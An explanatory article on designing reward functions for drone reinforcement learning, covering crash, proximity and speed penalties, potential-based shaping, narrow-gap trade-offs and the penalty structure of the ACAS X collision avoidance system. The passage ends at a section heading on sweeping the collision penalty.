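# Safety penalties in drone reward functions: collision avoidance, no-fly zones and emergency landing

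## How a drone learns from rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, such as one that controls a drone, by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total score. The scores come from a reward function, a formula that the drone's designers write in advance. It adds points for what they want, such as getting closer to a destination, and subtracts points, or penalties, for what they want to avoid, such as hitting a wall or entering forbidden airspace. The drone learns whatever behaviour earns the highest total, which may not be the behaviour its designers intended. What it learns therefore depends heavily on how they define the penalties and how large they make them.

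The method has had its clearest successes in racing. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a controller, trained in simulation, that won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in a knockout, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. The same system came third when four drones raced at once, because it had no means of avoiding the others. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on avoidance in *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to dodge a football flying at about 15 metres per second, outdoors and using only its own sensors. They add that most work of this kind stays in simulation or depends on indoor or external positioning systems. Racing among randomly placed obstacles is harder still. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement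 Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), earlier methods either fitted a single known track or trained on so much random variation that they learned no track well.

All of these are research or racing machines, not commercial delivery or survey drones. The learned part of a drone may also send its commands through conventional software. Huang and colleagues pass their trained network's commands to PX4, an open-source autopilot with hand-designed control loops. They describe PX4 as more common in industry than its rival Betaflight. Their system can also switch between the learned policy and a traditional controller.

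### One delivery flight, step by step

A drone might have to carry a parcel to a garden 100 metres away. At every step, which lasts one second in this example, its computer reads the drone's state, meaning its position, speed, tilt, battery charge and distance to the nearest obstacle. The computer then picks an action, such as how hard to drive each motor. The rule that turns the state into an action is called the policy. In current research the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network. The network can be small; the one that won in Abu Dhabi has three layers of 64 neurons.

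After each action, the reward function gives the drone a single number, called the reward. Each training flight, called an episode, starts at take-off or at a random point and ends with a crash, a landing or a time limit. Designers run the episodes in a simulator, where a crash reduces the reward but doesn't damage a real drone.

What the drone learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards in the flight, with later ones counted less:

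return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its full value. How far ahead the drone effectively plans also depends on the length of a step. For the delivery drone, 100 steps last 100 seconds, but for a controller that acts 500 times a second, as the one in Abu Dhabi did, they last a fifth of a second. The penalty for a danger many steps away may hardly affect the sum.

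### A typical drone reward

The delivery drone's reward at each step might be this sum:

reward = progress + arrival bonus − step cost − smoothness penalty − proximity penalty − crash penalty − no-fly-zone penalty + landing reward

| Term | When it applies | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Every step, in proportion to the metres gained | Guides the drone long before its first successful delivery |
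| Arrival bonus | Once, at the destination | Makes finishing worth more than getting near |
| Step cost | Every step, always the same small amount | Discourages dawdling |
| Smoothness penalty | Every step, growing with abrupt changes of command | Discourages jerky flight, which transfers badly from simulator to real motors |
| Proximity penalty | Every step spent closer to an obstacle than a set distance | Discourages close passes before any contact happens |
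| Crash penalty | Once, at a collision | Discourages the collision itself |
| No-fly-zone penalty | On entry, or at every step inside | Keeps the drone out of airspace closed by law or by the operator |
| Landing reward | Once, at touchdown, depending on the place and the drone's condition | Makes it worth landing in time when the battery or a sensor fails |

This sum is a composite. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for progress, smoothness, proximity, arrival, crashes, orientation and speed, but none for no-fly zones or emergency landings. It doesn't list a plain per-step penalty either, but one of its progress terms has the same effect because it subtracts an amount proportional to the remaining distance to the goal at every step.

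The terms in such a sum matter only relative to one another. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trains two kinds of racing controller, both with a crash penalty of 4. The controller that receives the drone's state directly earns 1 point for each gate it passes, so a crash cancels the reward for four gates. The controller that works from camera images earns 4 points per gate, so a crash cancels the reward for only one. The smoothness penalties have weights between 0.0001 and 0.05. Multiplying every term by ten would not change the best policy, so the crash penalty of 10 that Bahnam and colleagues used in all six of their competition networks was not necessarily harsher than the penalty of 4.

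Adding more terms to a reward function does not necessarily improve it. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones earned rewards for winning a race against an opponent, with nothing extra for flying fast. Their policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained with rewards for step-by-step progress, although both groups used the same simulator, network structure and hardware. This result concerns progress rewards in racing and does not show that drones can do without penalties for rare and dangerous events.

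Papers also differ in the sign they give penalties. The crash penalty of 4 appears in its paper's table as −4.0, while the one of 10 appears as a positive number. Sun and colleagues print one of their proximity penalties without a minus sign, so the formula, read literally, would reward the drone for approaching an obstacle. From here on, penalties are positive numbers subtracted from the reward, so a crash penalty of 10 lowers the reward by 10.

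### Charging for an event, ending the flight, or ruling it out

A penalty is only one way to discourage an event. Designers can charge for it and let the flight go on, and then the drone will still choose the event whenever it gains more than the charge. They can end the episode when the event happens. Or they can make it impossible, for example with separate software that refuses any command leading into a closed zone. In that case the drone faces a constraint, a limit it must respect, where a penalty is a price it may choose to pay. (Some training methods build constraints into the learning itself.)

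Ending the episode is often the heaviest penalty in the design, because the drone loses all the reward it could still have earned. Suppose the delivery drone is 50 metres from the garden and gets 5 metres closer with each step. It earns 1 point per metre and loses 1 point per step, so it nets 4 points per step for ten steps. It also gets an arrival bonus of 50 on the tenth step. At γ = 0.99, the ten steps are worth about 38 points now and the bonus about 46, for a total of 84. If the drone hits a tree and the episode ends, it loses those 84 points even without a crash penalty. A crash penalty of 10 raises the total loss to 94, nearly nine tenths of which comes from ending the episode.

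A reward function can work without a crash penalty. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a racing drone with rewards for progress and passing gates and a small penalty for fast rotation, but no term for collisions. The drone flew real tracks at up to 21 metres per second.

Designers can also make a collision end the episode only some of the time. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several drones train to race together, and whether a mid-air contact ends the episode is random, because some real contacts are survivable and a drone should learn to recover from them. If the delivery drone's flight ended after half of all contacts, it would lose an average of 42 points of future reward per contact instead of 84.

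The same arithmetic can also make crashing score higher than flying, which the designer did not intend. Suppose the drone is stuck in a headwind, making no progress, with 60 steps left before the time limit and a penalty of 1 point per step. Staying in the air is worth about −45 points, while crashing immediately, with a penalty of 10, is worth −10. Crashing scores higher here because it ends the flight, and the drone had only further penalties ahead of it.

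### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Most terms in the table are meant to change what the drone does, but designers add the progress term mainly so that the drone learns faster, and they would like some assurance that it has no other effect. Rewarding progress can also teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the fault with a simple example in which every move loses 1 point and the designer adds 3 for a move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can keep gaining points by repeating the pair for ever.

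The remedy comes from the paper on which Klassen was lecturing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that designers may add any reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are best. Here s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it, and Φ (phi), the potential, is any score that the designers assign to states. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares Φ to a landscape laid over the states: the drone earns points for climbing and pays them back when it descends. In the bicycle example a move back now costs the extra 3 points that the move forward earned, so the pair comes to −2 and riding in circles is a waste of time.

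This works in general because the intermediate potentials cancel. In the sum of discounted extra rewards over a whole flight, each of these potentials appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the remainder after T steps as γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same whatever the drone does, and the other term shrinks towards zero over a long flight if Φ is bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

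Researchers call this potential-based shaping. Its guarantee covers the best policy, not the speed or outcome of a particular training run. Wiewiora showed that, for simple learning methods that keep a table of estimated values, the extra reward has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. This can speed up learning, but a badly chosen Φ can slow it down. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, which drones use.

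An ordinary progress reward comes close to the potential form. Let Φ be minus the distance to the garden in metres; at γ = 1, F is then exactly the number of metres gained. (At γ = 0.99 the ordinary reward equals F minus one per cent of the remaining distance at each step, a slight extra push to hurry.)

A fixed penalty for each step spent in a particular place is not potential-based. Suppose, without discounting, that the straight route to the garden spends five steps inside a no-fly zone, the detour takes eight steps longer, and the drone loses 1 point per step. If the designers give the zone a potential of −20 and everywhere else 0, the drone loses 20 points on entering and regains them on leaving, so the straight route remains the best. If they instead subtract 20 points for every step inside, the straight route loses 100 points in the zone while the detour loses only 8 for its extra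 steps, so the detour becomes the best route. The penalty is meant to change the best policy in this way, but the theorem does not cover it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look best. A safety penalty therefore has no general guarantee, and whether it changes behaviour as intended depends on its size and on the other rewards and penalties.

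Even a correct potential can lead a drone to learn the wrong behaviour when flights can end in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 and one worth 100. If the worthless ending has a potential of 1,000 and the good one has a potential of 10, the learner prefers the worthless one for any γ above 10/99. His solution is to set Φ to zero in whatever state an episode ends.

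Crashes and landings both end a drone's flight. If Φ is again minus the distance to the garden, γ = 1 and the garden is 100 metres from the start, a drone that crashes 10 metres short collects 90 points of shaping, while one that detects a failing battery and lands safely 60 metres short collects 40. The crash earns 50 more points, and an ordinary progress reward would also favour it. If Φ is set to zero in the final state, both flights collect 100 points of shaping, so which one scores higher depends on the crash penalty and the landing reward.

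## Crash penalties and proximity penalties

A crash penalty and a proximity penalty both discourage collisions, but they depend on different things. Let d be the drone's clearance, the distance from its body to the nearest obstacle. The crash penalty depends only on whether the drone has touched something:

crash penalty = C if d ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

The proximity penalty, which the drone pays at every step, depends on the clearance itself:

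proximity penalty = k × f(d)

Here k is a weight and f is a function that decreases as d increases. The first rule gives no penalty for passing a tree at either 5 centimetres or 5 metres, while the second penalises the closer pass more.

### Why a crash penalty leaves little margin

Suppose a tree stands on the delivery drone's straight route to the garden. Passing farther from the tree makes the path longer, and each extra step subtracts 1 point. The crash penalty C is zero everywhere outside the tree, so the best-scoring path around it is the shortest one, which has zero clearance. Raising C from 10 to 500 doesn't change this, because C lowers the score only of paths that go through the tree.

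In real flights, the drone's position is uncertain, so the crash penalty has some influence on clearance. Suppose gusts push the drone sideways by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and each extra metre of clearance lowers the score by half a point because the flight takes longer. Suppose also that a crash lowers the score by 94 points, as in the earlier example, with 84 from lost future reward and 10 from the crash penalty. The clearance with the best average score is then about 69 centimetres. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 500 increases that clearance to only about 79 centimetres, because the chance of a gust strong enough to cause a crash falls very steeply with distance.

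A margin is also hard to learn from the crash penalty. At 69 centimetres, the drone hits the tree about once in 3,500 passes. The crash penalty is zero on all the others, however close they were, whereas a proximity penalty scores every pass. A margin learned from the crash penalty also covers only the disturbances that occur in training.

### A test on a robot arm

Hao (2026) tested the skimming argument in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, using a simulated robot arm, not a drone. The arm had to move its hand past two upright pillars, each 60 millimetres thick, to a target. Its controller had no information about the pillars, but they stood in almost the same places in every episode, drifting by at most 15 millimetres, so it could learn from the rewards to avoid them. The arm lost 0.05 points at each step, and another 0.2 for each step inside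 a pillar. Collisions did not end the episode, and the hand could pass straight through a pillar. Hao let episodes continue after collisions because, in early runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm without a proximity penalty ended up colliding every time.

Other training runs added a proximity penalty that begins 80 millimetres from each pillar:

penalty = 1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)², for d between 0 and 80 millimetres

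Hao also tried leaving out the proximity penalty and raising the crash penalty by a factor of 25 or 50. After training, Hao tested every controller with the original pillars and then with thicker ones, up to 110 millimetres across.

| Penalties in training | Training runs | Mean clearance, original pillars | Success without collision, original pillars | Success without collision, thickest pillars |
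|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Crash penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Crash penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Crash penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With the original pillars, the proximity penalty made no significant difference to the success rate. It did make a difference when the pillars were thicker than in training, because paths that had barely cleared the original pillars now hit the thicker ones. With the thickest pillars, all 30 runs with the proximity penalty still succeeded in at least half of their attempts, compared with 1 of the 10 runs with a crash penalty of 5 and 2 of the 10 with a crash penalty of 10. The modest gain at 10 resembles the example with gusts, since the drifting pillars create a crash risk that a larger penalty can reduce, but Hao did not test that explanation.

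Even when Hao gave the controller the pillars' positions and size, the version without a proximity penalty collided in 83.1 per cent of attempts at the thickest pillars, compared with at most 1.2 per cent with the penalty. Results were similar for two other learning algorithms, with clearances of about 8 millimetres without the penalty and 54 and 64 millimetres with it. The penalty also sped up learning. Collisions stopped permanently after a median of 15,000 training steps with it, compared with 127,500 without it.

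With the margin, the hand's path grew from 0.48 to 0.57 metres, about 19 per cent, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5 per cent of its targets instead of 99.0. Doubling the weight of the proximity penalty left 3 of 10 runs unable to reach the target. The hand kept the same distance from the centre of each pillar regardless of the pillar's thickness, so its clearance shrank from 47.9 to 22.9 millimetres as the pillars got thicker.

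These results carry over to drones only in part. At 0.2 points per step, the penalty for passing through a pillar was small, so some of the failures without a proximity penalty reflect that small penalty rather than skimming. The runs with penalties of 5 and 10 are better evidence, because the penalty for passing through was large and the clearance still stayed small in most of them. But a drone's crash normally ends the flight, which could not happen in the experiment, and Hao tried no crash penalty above 10.

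### Formulas for clearance

This table compares several possible shapes for the function f, using a margin of 1 metre. Each formula is scaled to reach 1 at contact, and the other constants are illustrative. The last row gives the penalty for each metre per second of speed.

| Penalty | Formula (d in metres) | 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 if d ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
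| Inverse distance | 0.1 / (d + 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear within a margin | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Quadratic within a margin | max(0, 1 − d)² | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Soft barrier | ln(1 + e^(−10d)) / ln 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Speed near obstacles | e^(−2d) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues include an inverse-distance penalty, λ/(d + b), in their collection of reward terms for quadrotors. Here λ is a weight and b is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty never falls to zero, even in open air, and it rises most steeply in the last few centimetres before contact. Its maximum, reached at contact, is λ/b, so halving b doubles it.

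A linear penalty rises evenly from the edge of the margin towards the surface, so each extra centimetre of clearance reduces it by the same amount until the drone reaches the edge. A quadratic penalty starts gently and steepens towards the surface, so the first centimetre of clearance reduces it most and the last reduces it very little. The drone therefore stops moving further away somewhere inside the margin, where the detour needed for another centimetre would lower the reward more than the reduced penalty would raise it. This is why Hao's arm settled at 48 millimetres and not at the full 80.

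*ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the quadratic form for a simulated quadrotor that navigates unknown rooms and obstacle fields with a depth camera. The proximity penalty is 5 × max(0, 1 − d)², where d is the horizontal distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. A collision occurs at 0.3 metres, where the proximity penalty reaches 2.45 points per step and the crash penalty adds a one-time 5 points. Reaching the goal earns 100 points.

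A soft barrier is a smooth version of a crash penalty. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) defines it as β₁ ln(1 + e^(β₂d)), with β₂ negative. It is close to zero until the drone is almost touching the obstacle, then grows in proportion to how far the drone has penetrated the surface. The formula must be smooth because *ClearNav* uses differentiable physics instead of standard reinforcement learning. This method calculates directly how a small change in the network would alter the cost of a whole simulated flight. A crash penalty doesn't help with that calculation because it is constant on each side of the surface, so a small change in the path leaves it the same. *ClearNav*'s cost has nine terms, and none of them is a one-off crash penalty.

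Sun and colleagues give a similar barrier with the same kind of sign problem as the earlier penalty. As printed, it rewards the drone for flying ever farther from everything, even in open space.

### Closing speed and speed in any direction

All the formulas so far that depend only on distance apply the penalty at every step. A drone that speeds past an obstacle therefore accumulates a smaller penalty than one that slows down, because it spends fewer steps nearby. This is the wrong incentive for a vehicle that may need to brake. Designers can correct it by multiplying the penalty by speed.

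Both Sun and colleagues and Azad and colleagues use the closing speed, the speed at which the drone approaches the nearest obstacle:

closing-speed penalty = closing speed × max(0, m − d)²

Here m is the margin, and the closing speed counts as zero when the drone is moving away or keeping its distance. With a margin of 1 metre, a drone flying straight at a wall at 4 metres per second receives a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1 point per step when it is half a metre away. The penalty is zero if it flies along the wall at the same speed and distance.

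Without discounting, the total penalty for an approach doesn't depend on the drone's speed, because doubling the speed doubles the penalty per step but halves the number of steps. The total depends only on how close the drone gets, and is proportional to (m − closest distance)³. Potential-based shaping would offset the penalty with a reward when the drone moves away again, but this formula doesn't, so it can change the best path.

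Azad and colleagues object to relying on this term and the soft barrier alone, for two reasons. Motion at right angles to the obstacle is free, however fast and however near. And the barrier takes effect only when the clearance is close to zero, too late for a drone that needs several metres to stop from 5 metres per second. They add a charge for being fast while close, whatever the direction of flight:

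speed penalty = speed × e^(−2 max(0, d − δ))

The constant δ is a buffer around the obstacle within which the penalty counts the drone's full speed. Beyond it the penalty fades quickly, so it is negligible in open space and the other reward terms did not need retuning.

They argue that near an obstacle the drone can reduce this penalty only by slowing down, which is true of a single step at a given distance. Over a whole passage, however, a drone flying at half the speed receives half the penalty per step for twice as many steps, so without discounting, the total for the same path is the same at any speed. The training still favours slowing down somewhat, because it discounts later penalties and ignores those after the end of each simulated stretch of flight. Keeping farther from the obstacle lowers the total in any case.

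The evidence for the speed penalty comes mainly from unfamiliar scenes. In scenes like those used in training, drones with and without it both succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. Azad and colleagues also commanded both versions to fly at 2 to 4 metres per second through four new kinds of scene, with 512 flights each. Adding the penalty alone cut collisions from 8.4 to 2.6 per cent and raised success from 90.6 to 97.2 per cent. The benefit came in the cluttered scenes; in those with few obstacles, both versions collided in 1.6 per cent of flights. The version with the penalty flew faster, at 2.73 metres per second against 2.04, so slower flight overall cannot explain the result, though the two versions were not perfectly matched.

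The full ClearNav system adds two terms that turn the camera towards the path ahead and discourage sideways flight, and it was trained over a wider range of speeds. Across 18 kinds of scene and 2,304 flights per version, it cut the collision rate from 8.2 to 2.9 per cent. In the tightest cluster of obstacles, however, the rate rose from 8.6 to 10.9 per cent, which Azad and colleagues tentatively attribute to higher speed.

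Penalising speed in every direction can be counterproductive around moving obstacles, because it discourages the drone from accelerating away from an approaching obstacle, even when that may be the safest response. In tests with crossing obstacles, the speed penalty alone reduced the collision rate from 16.7 to 4.2 per cent when the obstacles moved at 1 metre per second, but raised it from 20.8 to 45.8 per cent at 2 metres per second. These figures are rough, since each version made only 24 flights at each speed, but they give little support for using the penalty unchanged in encounters with other aircraft.

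### Obstacles outside the camera's view

A proximity penalty can also apply to an obstacle that the drone cannot detect. Azad and colleagues calculate clearance in every direction from the simulator's exact geometry, while the drone sees only an 89-degree view ahead. During training it may be penalised for drifting towards a wall beside it that it cannot see. The two extra terms in ClearNav address this by encouraging the drone to fly where it is looking.

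Gao and colleagues measured the effect of one such term, a forward-cone penalty on horizontal motion more than 20 degrees away from the camera's direction. They trained the system three times with the penalty and three times without it, then tested each trained version in 1,560 unseen simulated scenes. Without the penalty, the success rate fell from 96.3 to 89.9 per cent and the collision rate rose from 3.6 to 9.9 per cent. The share of distance flown within 30 degrees of the camera's direction fell from 92.4 to 40.1 per cent.

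In the version without the forward cone, 77 per cent of collisions happened while the drone was moving more than 30 degrees away from where its camera pointed. A proximity penalty with a one-metre margin therefore left many collisions that a rule about the direction of flight could prevent. The experiment does not measure the value of the quadratic proximity penalty, because both versions included it.

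### Margins without a proximity penalty

Verraest and colleagues ended the episode when a drone hit a racing gate but added no penalty, because in their experiments a penalty hindered learning and did nothing that ending the episode didn't already do. They report no figures for this comparison, but their reward settings suggest why a penalty would add little. A drone flying at 10 metres per second earns 50 points per second for progress. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 90 steps per second, the discounted reward for a long flight at that speed is about 185 points, before counting any gates. A penalty of 10 would therefore increase the loss from a crash by only about 5 per cent.

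They do not explain why the penalty hindered learning. One plausible reason is that an untrained drone hits most of the gates it reaches, so a penalty makes approaching a gate look worse than staying away from it.

Designers can also create a margin by counting a crash before the drone hits anything. Verraest and colleagues end the episode if a drone flying below half a metre descends faster than 1 metre per second or tilts by more than 60 degrees. As a result, the drone learned to climb before accelerating forward. Azad and colleagues trained with a collision radius of 30 centimetres and tested with 25, which gave every version 5 centimetres to spare. The drone may still skim the boundary used in training, which lies outside the real obstacle.

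Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, apply the same idea to the drone's vision. Their reward has a crash penalty of 10 and no proximity penalty. For training, they alter each depth image so that the outlines of obstacles grow by the size of the drone and their surfaces move closer by half that size. A network learns to reconstruct the altered image from the unaltered one, and the policy takes that network's internal summary of the image as input. In flight, the drone needs only unaltered images.

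Hong and colleagues compared two versions with the same reward and the same kind of memory for recent images, one using ordinary images and the other altered ones. Among obstacles 1 to 5 centimetres thick, far thinner than any in training, the altered images raised the success rate from 43 to 77 per cent. In a mixture of obstacles between 1 centimetre and 5 metres thick, the rate rose from 52 to 81 per cent. They did not report how far the drones stayed from obstacles, so part of the gain may come from noticing thin obstacles rather than keeping farther from them.

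### A gap narrower than twice the margin

The difference between these formulas is clearest in a gap so narrow that the margins of its two walls overlap. Suppose the delivery drone must fly between two buildings 1.2 metres apart, with a proximity margin of 1 metre. If we ignore the drone's width, it is only 60 centimetres from each wall even in the middle, so every position in the gap incurs a penalty under a linear or quadratic formula. Whether the penalty encourages the drone to stay in the middle depends on the formula and on whether the designer adds the penalties for both walls or counts only the nearest.

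| Penalty per step | In the middle | 30 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, both walls added | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear, nearest wall only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic, both walls added | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic, nearest wall only | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Closing speed, flying parallel to the walls | 0 | 0 |
| Speed near obstacles, per m/s, nearest wall only | 0.30 | 0.55 |

With a linear penalty for both walls, moving sideways lowers the penalty from one wall by exactly as much as it raises the penalty from the other. The total stays constant until the drone comes within 20 centimetres of a wall, so across most of the gap it gives no more guidance than a crash penalty. The closing-speed penalty is also constant for a drone that flies straight ahead. The quadratic penalties and ClearNav's speed penalty all encourage the drone to fly in the middle.

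A penalty that is lowest in the middle of a gap can still discourage the drone from flying through it. In the reward of Gao and colleagues, a drone in the middle of a 1-metre-wide gap loses 1.25 points per step. At its top forward speed of about 1.3 metres per second, and with 20 steps per second, it loses about 19 points per metre. A detour has no per-step penalty, but each step of delay reduces the value of the 100-point arrival reward by about 0.3 points, or 4.6 points per metre. A passage 1 metre long is therefore worth flying only if it shortens the route by roughly 4 metres or more. If there is no other route, the value of reaching the goal has to exceed the total penalty, or the drone scores higher by staying where it is.

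In the simulations, the proximity penalty did not keep the drone out of narrow gaps, and it did not reliably get it through safely without the forward-cone penalty, which governs the direction of flight. Gao and colleagues tested 300 scenes, including 50 with a single gap of 1.0 to 1.15 metres, narrower than any slit in the training scenes. The three trained systems together failed about 27 times in 900 flights. Without the forward-cone penalty there were 89 failures, all of them collisions, and 67 of those happened in the 150 flights through the narrow gap.

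Hao's arm could likewise go between the two pillars or around them. The corridor between them was 63.7 millimetres wide, so a hand in the middle had about 32 millimetres of clearance on each side, well inside the 80-millimetre margin. The two penalties together subtracted about 1.09 points per step there. Each extra step on a detour subtracted 0.05 points plus the remaining distance to the target in metres. The mean clearance was 47.9 millimetres, more than the corridor allowed, so at least some of the learned paths went around the pair.

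A racing drone must fly through gates, so Verraest and colleagues replace the proximity penalty with a reward for centring. The drone earns 30 points for passing through the exact centre of a gate, and the reward falls linearly to zero at the edge, with 15 points at the halfway point. This encourages the drone to keep clear of the frame without penalising it for entering the gate.

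## Weighing a collision against needless avoidance manoeuvres

A drone can avoid a tree by flying a slightly longer path, because the tree stays where it is. Another aircraft may turn at any moment, but it will usually pass safely even if the drone does nothing. A drone that swerves for every passing aircraft wastes time and battery, while one that waits too long may no longer be able to escape. Among systems that balance these two mistakes numerically, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) has gone furthest towards use on real aircraft. It is a family of systems for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

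### From rules to penalties

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large passenger aircraft must carry. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in time, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough vertical distance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do. But as traffic grew, TCAS began to issue many needless alerts, and its rules were hard to fix because changing one could unpredictably affect both the collision risk and the alert rate.

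For ACAS X, the designers instead write a reward function, and a computer works out which manoeuvre has the best average result in each situation. The versions differ mainly in the manoeuvres available. ACAS Xa, for airliners, issues instructions to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for large uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small ones, can also issue instructions to turn, because these aircraft often climb too slowly to escape vertically. ACAS Xr will extend the system to helicopters and air taxis. In all versions, an alert is an instruction to manoeuvre that a pilot or an autopilot carries out.

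### What counts as a near collision

The largest penalty in ACAS X applies to a near mid-air collision, or NMAC. In the versions for crewed aircraft, an NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other at the same time. Katz and Moss's review cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision. If only actual collisions mattered, a penalty of 1,000 per NMAC would therefore equal a penalty of more than 10,000 per collision. The wide boundary also gives the aircraft a safety margin, similar to the one designers create when they train a drone by counting a crash before the drone touches anything.

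This volume suits airliners better than small drones. Two delivery drones passing 100 metres apart at the same height would count as an NMAC, although neither was close to being hit. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) derives smaller volumes by setting an upper limit on the chance that an NMAC is also a collision, then finding the smallest volume that stays within that limit. The ACAS sXu standard, DO-396, has its own smaller volume, the sNMAC, and ASTM, a standards organisation, uses a matching measure for encounters between drones. If the penalty stays the same but the volume shrinks, a drone can pass closer to other aircraft without losing points.

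### Solving the problem in advance

ACAS X's designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They specify the possible states and actions, the probability of moving from each state to every other, and the rewards. Because the probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the best policy without learning it by trial and error in training flights.

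For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous alert. The probabilities allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft, called the intruder, and for delays in the pilot's response. The reward function has a large penalty for an NMAC and small penalties for issuing an alert, strengthening it (for instance, from a gentle descent to a steep one) and reversing it. The state must include the previous alert because the computer could not otherwise distinguish a reversal from a new alert.

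The calculation, called value iteration, starts at the end of the encounter, when the aircraft either are or aren't in an NMAC, and works backwards one step at a time:

value(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best value(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The calculation runs backwards, so the best value of s′ is already known. The results go into a table with one value for each state and action pair.

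In flight, the computer looks up these values and picks the action with the highest one. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's value over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by likelihood. It can also subtract further penalties at this stage, which act as constraints if they are large enough. For example, if the other aircraft has sent the message "do not climb", a large penalty on every climb in effect forbids climbing.

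### When an alert is worth its penalty

The ratio of the penalties determines how early the system acts. Suppose the delivery drone meets a light aircraft at the same height. An alert now would lower its score by 1 point and leave a 0.1 per cent chance of an NMAC. If the drone waits ten seconds, there is an 80 per cent chance that the other aircraft will drift clear by itself. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the drone has to alert late, with a 1 per cent chance of an NMAC. If C is the NMAC penalty, the average losses are:

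| Choice | Average loss | C = 500 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 1 + 0.001C | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Wait, and alert only if necessary | 0.2 × (1 + 0.01C) | 1.2 | 2.2 |

At 500 it is better to wait, and at 1,000 it is better to alert immediately. The change comes at 800.

When waiting isn't an option, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than the alert penalty divided by the NMAC penalty. Just before a collision, if neither climbing nor descending can still prevent the NMAC, the best-scoring action is therefore to do nothing, because an alert would only add its own penalty. Katz and Moss's review illustrates this with a simplified policy. Raising C doesn't change the result, because the reduction in risk is zero. A real aircraft might still benefit from trying to climb or descend, since the model could be wrong about what the aircraft can achieve.

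The timing also depends on which manoeuvres are available. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, kept the structure of ACAS Xu's reward function but allowed only speed changes. Changing speed separates aircraft slowly, so the system alerted earlier and three to four times as often as the versions that turn or climb. It was still less safe, with 6 to 69 times their risk in one set of simulated encounters. In a head-on encounter at the same height, slowing down only delays the collision, so no penalty could make this system safe.

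### Sweeping the collision penalty

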